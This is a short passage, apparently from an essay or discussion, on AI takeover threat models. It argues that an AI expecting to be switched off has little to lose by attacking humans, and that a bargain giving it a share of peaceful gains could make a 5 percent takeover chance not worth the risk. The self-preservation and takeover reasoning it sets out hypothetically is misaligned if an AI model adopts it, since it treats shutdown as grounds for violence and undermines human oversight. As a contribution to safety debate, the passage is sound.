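Humans can act first against an AI that is still on its developer's computers by switching it off, and they would lose far less that way than in a war. An AI that expects to be switched off has little to lose by attacking, even at poor odds. It would choose differently if it had something to gain from peace. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* thinks that AIs of roughly human ability are more likely to admit that their values differ from human values and pursue their goals without violence. If peaceful coexistence gave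 the AI a tenth of what it could get by taking over, a 5 percent chance of takeover would no longer be worth the risk, as long as the AI believed that humans would keep the bargain.
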